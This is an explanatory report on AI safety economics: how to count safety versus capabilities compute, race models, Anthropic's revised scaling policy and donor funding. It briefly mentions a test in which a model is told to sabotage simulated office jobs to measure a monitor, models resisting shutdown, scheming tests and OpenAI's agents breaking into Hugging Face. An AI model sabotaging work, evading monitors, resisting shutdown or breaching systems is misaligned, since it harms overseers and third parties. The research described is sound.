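A company might use thousands of chips for several weeks to train its next flagship model on people's ratings of its answers, hoping to make it more honest. This training should count as a capabilities activity, whatever the company's motive, because it also makes the model more useful. If the company could exclude the training from capabilities by calling it honesty training, it could exclude much of the work on its next product in the same way.

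Another company has a finished model carry out a million simulated office jobs, with instructions to commit sabotage in some of them, to measure how often a monitoring program detects it. This uses a lot of compute, but it is a good candidate for the exemption for narrow safety activities because it tests a safeguard and leaves the model unchanged. That should change if the company later trains a new model on the records of successful jobs. A million worked examples of office tasks are valuable training data, and if the rule ignored this, companies would have an incentive to produce such data in the name of safety.

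The April 2026 project on weak supervisors is the hardest to classify. Its purpose was safety, but a better way of training strong models with weak supervision could also help a company build stronger models. If we prefer to overcount capabilities work, the project belongs in that category. But its classification hardly matters, because it used only $18,000 of compute, about two-millionths of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The classification would matter if Anthropic repeated the work on models the size of those it sells, using thousands of times as much compute.

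Dean and Larsen concede that they can't give a precise definition either. They think the exact wording matters little, as long as a company can't use exempt compute to greatly improve capabilities. That seems right for a limit on capabilities research, but less helpful for measuring how much safety research a company does. A rule that counts nearly all mixed work as capabilities will make the safety share look small even at a company where much of that work is meant to prevent harm. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants outside auditors to verify the companies' figures, but auditors can only check whether a company has followed the definition it was given.

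Strict classification could also change which safety research companies do. Under a limit on capabilities compute, honesty training for a flagship model would draw on the same allowance as training it to code better. Managers might cut the honesty training first, or move their safety researchers to narrower projects that don't use up the allowance. If exempt and limited work prove too hard to tell apart, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety activities as well. The rule would then be easier to enforce, but a company that had reached its limit could no longer use its spare compute for safety research.

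## Why competing companies may do too little safety work

Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research compute for safety in the one week it measured. That might be enough if the dangers are small or the research needs little compute. But a company can do too little safety work even when its managers understand the dangers, because it bears only part of the harm it may cause and the safety research it publishes also helps its rivals. A company that slows down to be careful may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

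### Harm to others and help to rivals

Suppose a safety project costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $100 million of expected damage, so it is well worth doing. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the project saves it $10 million, and a manager who looks only at profit will turn it down.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace, and much of the potential harm from AI would fall on third parties. The problem is most extreme for catastrophes, because no court can make a company pay more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion therefore has no more financial reason to avoid causing $50 trillion in damage than to avoid causing $1 trillion.

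A company may not fund safety research when its competitors would share the benefit. Suppose five companies would each gain $6 million from a safety method that costs $20 million to develop. Together they would gain $30 million, but a company that developed and published the method alone would lose $14 million, so each would rather wait for another to do the work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is prone to this problem because it consists mostly of ideas, which spread easily, and because most of the cost comes up front. It recommends public grants and perhaps compulsory insurance. If the AI companies jointly owned the insurer, it could fund research on behalf of them all.

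A company could keep its safety methods secret, but it has some reason to share them with rivals, because a catastrophe at a careless rival might hurt it too. A company also has less business reason to do any safety work, including testing its own model before release, if it won't have to compensate the people it harms. This problem is wider than that of rivals benefiting from a company's safety work, which arises only when they can copy the work.

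### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the competition as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has:

- a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *μ*, which is how good it is at building AI
- a level of safety precautions *s*, which it chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete)
- an enmity *e* towards the other teams, from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster)

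Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. If it goes just below, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

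*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

If the leader's capability is 0.8 and the runner-up's is 0.6, the gap is 0.2. To win under full enmity, the leader must limit its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it can raise that level to 0.4. If enmity is 0.2 or less, it can take every precaution and still win.

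The average gap between the top two teams shrinks as the number of teams grows. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, *n* teams divide that range into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the gap is one of those pieces. It therefore averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With full enmity, the leader's safety equals the gap, so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

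Racing makes the teams worse off by their own standards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, gives a formula for a team's expected payoff before anyone knows who is ahead. For two teams with full enmity, that payoff is 1/6, because each team has a 1/2 chance of winning and the winner's AI has a 1/3 chance of working. If both could bind themselves to full safety, each would expect 1/2. But a team that knows it is behind gains nothing from such a deal, since the leader would win anyway. An agreement should therefore be easier to reach before the teams know who is ahead.

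### Fewer teams can mean more safety

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities run from 0 to 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
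| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is higher with five teams than with two in every column, so concentration may have a safety benefit. A few leading companies may be able to do more safety work than 20 equal competitors could. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

However, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 6, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

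However, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, and a concentrated industry may have no clear leader. The best American and Chinese models were nearly level in March 2026. A few closely matched companies may be the worst arrangement, because power is in few hands and no company has a lead that gives it room for safety work. Enmity between teams also matters about as much as the number of teams. In the model, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two teams with full enmity.

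Even a company with no competitors might take too much risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that a monopolist keeps developing AI until the extra profit no longer outweighs the danger of losing its business. It ignores what everyone else would lose. Concentration could therefore stop companies from racing but still leave other people uncompensated for the harm AI causes them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each company races harder when there are more competitors, but points to a different remedy. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, open releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals.

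### Whether the prize or the harm matters more

Gan tried to separate the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of ignoring harm to others. In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. If a rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent.

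If the prize is removed but each company still ignores the danger it creates for the others, the gap between those two risks shrinks by more than 90 per cent. How much of the gap is attributed to the prize depends on which effect is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest for the prize explains 65 per cent of the gap if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent.

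These percentages probably give competition too much weight. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend half their compute on capabilities research. The model therefore attributes to competition anything else that makes companies hurry, such as a belief that their models are safe. It also counts only the companies' own losses from a catastrophe, which leaves out most of the harm. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are also assumptions, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

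### How well the race model fits AI companies

In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once and never react to each other, whereas real companies watch their rivals and can change course. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that decide at every moment whether to keep racing. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where a company would want to stop even if its rival already had, so whichever stops first can count on the other to follow. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster is certain.

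This result is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two concern different information. The danger comes from knowing how capable a rival is, since the leader can then see how many precautions it must skip to stay ahead. A company can stop more safely if it knows whether its rival has stopped. Openness about stopping can still do harm, because a company that expects quick confirmation may wait for its rival to stop first.

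*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause and restart AI development, and assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate. The companies race when the danger is low, but can hold each other back without government intervention when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last, depending largely on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder if companies hide their newest models, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

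The assumption that precautions always slow development is too strong, since training on human feedback made AI models both safer and easier to sell. Full enmity is also extreme, because few executives can consider a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe that might kill them. No company has so far won the whole market by being first, and Chinese developers about half a year behind still find customers. A winner might still take everything if self-improving AI made an early lead permanent, and executives who expect that have reason to race as the model describes.

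People may not calculate as carefully as the teams in the model do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

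The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to play unsafely just after their rival had done so. Those who were behind also took more risks, as the race model would suggest, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people treat a danger that everyone shares.

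### Commercial reasons to invest in safety

Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Agencies therefore pay to make their own chatbots safer, and generally spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to win customers from the others. The developer's safety work benefits all the agencies, but the developer gets back only part of that benefit in fees, so it may spend too little.

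The risk of losing customers deters carelessness only if customers are likely enough to find out about it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that divide a market in proportion to their speed, except that a team gets nothing if its carelessness is exposed. Suppose carelessness doubles a team's speed. Against one careful rival, a careless team that avoids exposure would win two-thirds of the market instead of half. Carelessness therefore raises its expected share only if the chance of exposure is below a quarter.

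Customers quickly notice bad advice, but they can't easily tell whether a model would resist being shut down. Companies therefore gain much more customer trust from safety in the broad sense than from research on loss of control. Tsoy's model does not include catastrophes.

Legal liability addresses the main problem directly by making companies pay for some of the harm they cause. It works best when victims can identify the company responsible and that company can pay, but neither may be true after a large catastrophe.

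Regulation can require safety work even when it is unprofitable. California, New York and the European Union have begun requiring frontier companies to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The US government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. In August 2026, it agreed a framework with leading AI companies but kept the rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The following month, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the audits could reduce risk but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

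Safety can also help a company recruit. When new employees chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and wants rivals to adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, although economists regard such copying as a reason for companies to underinvest. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the story. He also concedes that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom.

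Some independent evidence suggests that rivals copy each other. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar plans within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But copying a document costs a company much less than delaying a product, so rivals may be less willing to copy a delay.

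### Anthropic's revised policy

Under the original policy, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards as its models became more capable, and would pause if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause. It also turned some of the strictest safeguards, including security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry.

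The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument resembles the race model, in which a team that takes too many precautions loses to a less careful one.

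Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often did not show whether a model was dangerous enough to require new safeguards. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but that did not prove they were dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone, since a RAND report had called the highest level of security "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would also have faced the testing and security problems.

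Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

Three new commitments depend on what rivals do:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.
- If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will match their safety and delay until it does.
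- If one competitor finds a better safeguard at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The promise about a clear lead resembles the *D*/*e* rule, because Anthropic would use its lead for safety work and stop once the lead was gone. The other two promise to be careful if others are.

In the revision, Anthropic is no longer willing to promise to stop by itself, and it blames competition. This does not establish that competition has already made the company less safe. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it kept its existing safeguards, including the filters against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025 without waiting for an industry agreement and, by its own account, at reasonable cost. The revision contains no figures for safety research, so the safety share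 could have risen or fallen that month. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would have protected part of that share whatever its rivals did.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses it of abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always said it might change key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. An earlier version of the policy did include such a clause, in a footnote. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they worry that other companies will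 use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### Calls to slow down and insiders' accounts

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, competition is making both companies go faster than their leaders would like, though it is easy to endorse a pause when nobody expects one.

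*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. Under this proposal, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', whatever its rivals did, but common limits on speed would require the cooperation of other companies and governments. This is what the theory predicts, because Anthropic need not lose its lead by letting in evaluators but might lose it by slowing down alone.

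A wish to protect Anthropic's lead would explain Amodei's proposed slowdown just as well as a sincere fear of the race would. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposal.

Unnamed industry insiders told Axios that the race for AI supremacy might be impossible to reconcile with safety. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) makes this case largely on financial grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and Goldman Sachs expected more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years. Companies must keep improving their models to justify such sums. This gives them a strong motive to move fast, but it doesn't show how managers divide their budgets.

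Neither insider Mills names worked at a frontier company at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project. He has since given talks to current employees at AI companies, and describes "conflicted feelings" among them and constant discussion of whether they should stop. Akshay Krishnaswamy, the chief architect at the software company Palantir, thinks people can work out how to make more powerful models safe. Kokotajlo's account suggests some employees have doubts, but not that their managers cut safety work to keep up with rivals. Jan Leike complained that his safety team at OpenAI ran short of compute after the company had promised it 20 per cent. His complaint is more direct evidence that products came first.

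A proper test of the theory would track a company's safety share over several years as its competitors caught up or fell behind. No frontier company has published those figures. Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences rose steeply after 2023, as competition intensified, but most of the additional papers had no known link to the frontier companies. The rise is therefore consistent with the theory, since competition could have held back safety research inside those companies while it grew elsewhere.

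## Who pays for safety research outside the companies

Philanthropists pay for much of the organised AI safety work outside the companies. They expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. More than half of it comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. A growing share comes from people whose wealth depends on the companies that safety researchers study.

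### The main donors

The fullest list of donors is in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects in public. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
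| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1m | $4m |
| Three smaller funders | $6m | $29m |
| Total | about $566m | about $1,852m |

The totals count some money twice because some of these funders give to others on the list. They also include money for policy work and training programmes, so research gets less than the totals shown.

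Donor funding for AI safety has grown very fast. In 2017, all donors together gave about $9 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million.

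The money comes from fewer sources than the number of funders suggests. Coefficient gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and the investor Jaan Tallinn supplied the rest. The research institute FAR.AI had several principal supporters in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), but they included Coefficient and CSET, which has itself received money from Open Philanthropy.

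The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects. It gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, even as the field grew, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, businesses and policy work. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has taken over some of this role and has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000.

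Governments support safety research partly by employing people, for instance at the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office, and Manifund's totals leave out their salaries. Known government grants are small compared with Coefficient's. The UK institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of just over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on problems such as interpretability and control.

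AI companies often give outside researchers computing power rather than cash. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a joint safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023. It announced no grants from the fund in the first ten months of 2026, and the fund seems to be winding down.

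### Promises and payments

Much of the 2026 money has not reached researchers yet. Coefficient counts the money it commits, and its grants often last several years. Its $68 million for Epoch AI, for example, covers three years, or about $23 million a year.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments and paid out nearly $200 million by late September 2026. Those figures include its work on curing diseases. In June, it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models, defence against biological and cyber attacks, and the effects of AI on young people. By November, it had not published a list of recipients. The $250 million in the table is therefore a guess, and safety research may get only a small part of it.

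Gifts from AI company staff could eventually exceed all of this. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Each owned roughly 1.8 per cent of the company in early 2026, according to an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* If they still own that much, their pledges come to about $150 billion.

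These pledges have no fixed timetable, and much of the money may go to other causes, such as malaria bed nets. The writer Nan Ransohoff estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year to all causes once both companies have gone public. A twentieth of the lower figure would equal the total donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

Election spending is separate because it doesn't fund research. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American elections by October 2026. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its causes in 2025.

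### The companies' much larger budgets

No frontier company publishes what it spends on research, but leaked accounts give a rough upper limit for Anthropic. 鲍 reports in *AI泡沫破了吗？* that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted gross margin of 85 per cent and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. The gap between the two margins is 74 per cent of revenue, or about $12.4 billion. That amount includes research, sales and administration but not the direct cost of serving customers, and the adjustments may leave out some expenses.

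At that rate, Anthropic spends as much in two weeks as all the donors in the table expect to give in 2026. If only half of the $12.4 billion went to research, its research spending would take four weeks to reach that amount.

Anthropic's own safety research may also be on a similar scale to the donors' entire giving. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. If half of that was for research, and safety got the 6 per cent that Anthropic measured in July, safety research used about $300 million of compute in three months, or $1.2 billion a year. This calculation applies one week's safety share to a whole year and uses OpenAI's figure for the half spent on research. But if it is roughly right, outside groups can't replace the companies' safety teams by raising more money from their current donors.

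### What a dominant funder can change

In 2025, Coefficient provided about 72 per cent of the funding in Manifund's list. A funder that large could decide which groups survive and lead groups to propose the work it prefers.

There is some evidence that Coefficient's decisions determine which groups get started. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker there, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI company and started an organisation with Coefficient's money. She thinks the grant would probably not have happened if Coefficient had been slower, because both had other job offers.

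Funders also turn people away for reasons other than the quality of their research. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to the researcher's public statements.

It is harder to show that rejection by a funder forces a group to close. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. PauseAI US still exists, though it is plausible but unproven that Coefficient's refusal kept it smaller.

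Applicants have obvious reasons to adapt their proposals to a funder's preferences. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call worth about $40 million, listed 21 research areas, starred the funder's favourites and marked others as having a "high bar". A researcher with two good ideas, only one of them in a starred area, would sensibly submit that one, though nobody has compared what applicants proposed with what they would otherwise have done.

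Better evidence comes from a case where a funder suggested the project. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, proposed that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy start a fellowship. The institute had already considered it, but his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. The newsletter *Funding Anthropalypse* advises applicants seeking the new money from AI companies to become "legibly excellent", so that the evaluators and donors whom AI company staff trust will recommend them.

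The way this research is funded may discourage work whose value is hard to demonstrate. Braun (2026) complains in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives are biased against ambitious research. Another researcher replied that ambitious interpretability work had probably harmed the field by occupying people who could have done something better. If so, a funder that discouraged such work would have done some good.

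Coefficient has much less influence over safety research as a whole than over specialist nonprofits. In 2024, 68 per cent of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in recorded technical safety grants went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*. Yet interpretability and alignment training remained the largest subfields at the main conferences, and Open Philanthropy was named in the acknowledgements of only about one safety paper in 20 there. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 323 events in the field since 2005, also finds that money and research attention rarely align, and that one tends to follow the other by years.

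### Too few people to assess ideas

Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world were making AI safety grants in March 2026. Dividing the $1.85 billion expected for the year among them gives $31–62 million each. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, writes that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions of dollars that person would have granted usually go unspent for another year.

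But more grantmakers would help only if there were enough good proposals. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that it had been short of grantmakers. He added that when the organisation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

Small projects can still be short of money even when large funders are short of staff. In 2026, the grantmaking.ai scheme had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 received funding.

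A funder can give more money with the same staff by making larger grants. The average grant in Coefficient's two main AI funds rose from about $1.8 million in 2025 to $3.3 million in the 2026 grants published by November. The 2026 figure excludes the largest grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation. Coefficient says it makes large grants where it has strong conviction. The shortage of staff is probably another reason, since one $20 million grant takes less work than forty grants of $500,000. Small and unfamiliar ideas would then get less attention, but Coefficient has not published figures on the proposals it had no time to consider.

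Coefficient has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. The faster process lets each grantmaker assess more ideas, but leaves fewer people to catch a mistake.

### If AI shares fall

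A fall in the value of AI companies could cut safety funding just as nonprofits have expanded to use it. Suppose a donor promises shares worth $10 million and a nonprofit hires 40 people for a year at $250,000 each. If the shares lose 80 per cent of their value before the donor sells them, the remaining $2 million pays for eight of them.

For a strategy meeting in October, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, wrote a set of questions that included how likely the frontier companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their valuation or revenue within two years (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). One person he consulted said that Claude had put the chance at 10 per cent, but that their own guess would have been higher. Both estimates are opinions and do not come from a model of the market.

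Chen also suspects that donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI. The OpenAI Foundation plainly does. Moskovitz's exposure is less clear. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts his fortune at about $17 billion in 2025, the year he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. That stake was equal to about 3 per cent of his fortune, but it has probably grown a lot since. A crash would also hit Meta, Facebook's parent company, if it spread to the rest of the technology industry.

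Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that his forecast depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and Anthropic has since done so.

Someone replied to Chen that safety funding would be worth much less after a crash. That makes sense if shares fall because AI has stopped improving. But Chen mentions that the government could also shut down Anthropic in favour of a competitor, in which case AI development would continue while the money from Anthropic's shares disappeared.

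Safety groups have lost a major donor before. In 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed after its founder's fraud, and nonprofits that had counted on grants from its Future Fund did not get them. The money from Anthropic comes from a real business, so a crash should not force nonprofits to return what they have already received, but it could leave them unable to pay their staff.

### Conflicts of interest

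Donors who own shares in an AI company lose money if a damning report lowers its share price. An evaluator that depends on those donors therefore has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Anthropic's policy says reviewers must have no financial interest in the company.

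In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the money and staff that link AI companies, charities and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. Many of the links run through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. He asks whether people would trust an oil-industry evaluator with similar ties. He shows that conflicts of interest exist, but not that they have changed any evaluator's findings.

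Such ties could also make an evaluator too harsh. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, to help investigate. Money from Anthropic's shares could bias an investigator against its rival OpenAI as easily as in favour of Anthropic.

Donors may have more influence on which projects exist than on what those projects find. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's employees share friends, information, advisers and a financial interest, so their donations will be similar enough to shape the field. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, goes further and wants people outside the movement to take the lead. Most of the money has not yet arrived, so these are predictions, and they would be less likely to come true if government funding grew.

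Organisations differ in how they handle conflicts of interest. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and Astralis takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from the companies. When Coefficient invests in an AI company, it now normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient gains nothing if its policy work helps that company.

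Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and Transformer, and both disclose this. The funding did not stop Transformer from printing Elmore's accusation, but much of the published evidence about Coefficient, AI safety's largest donor, comes from organisations it funds.

### Research that donors started

Defenders of the large donors reply that the donors paid for safety research when hardly anyone else would. Open Philanthropy was funding it before OpenAI existed. From 2019, it also employed its own researchers to study when powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

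Apollo Research, for example, started in May 2023 with eight people and about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Donors on Manifund added $335,000 later that year. According to *Regranting in 2026*, Apollo built the first empirical tests for scheming and went on to test models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. It now has around 40 people. Redwood Research, another of Coefficient's grantees, pioneered work on control. When governments set up AI safety institutes, they hired many people who had gained experience in donor-funded programmes.

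The reply is convincing for subjects such as scheming and control, which still had very few papers at the main conferences by 2026. It is less convincing for safety in the broad sense, where researchers were already publishing thousands of articles a year. The success stories also come mostly from the funders and people close to them, who have reason to remember the grants that worked.

One donor should not still provide half the money just because a few bold donors may have been essential when the field was tiny. Coefficient agrees, and has asked other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Few have come forward so far. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been giving to AI safety for a long time.

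## Where safety researchers work and how employers affect their research

A frontier company can offer a safety researcher two or three times what a donor-funded nonprofit pays, and access to models that few outsiders have seen. In return, the company decides what its staff work on and what they may publish. People in the field disagree about whether safety researchers who take these jobs make AI safer or mostly help the company.

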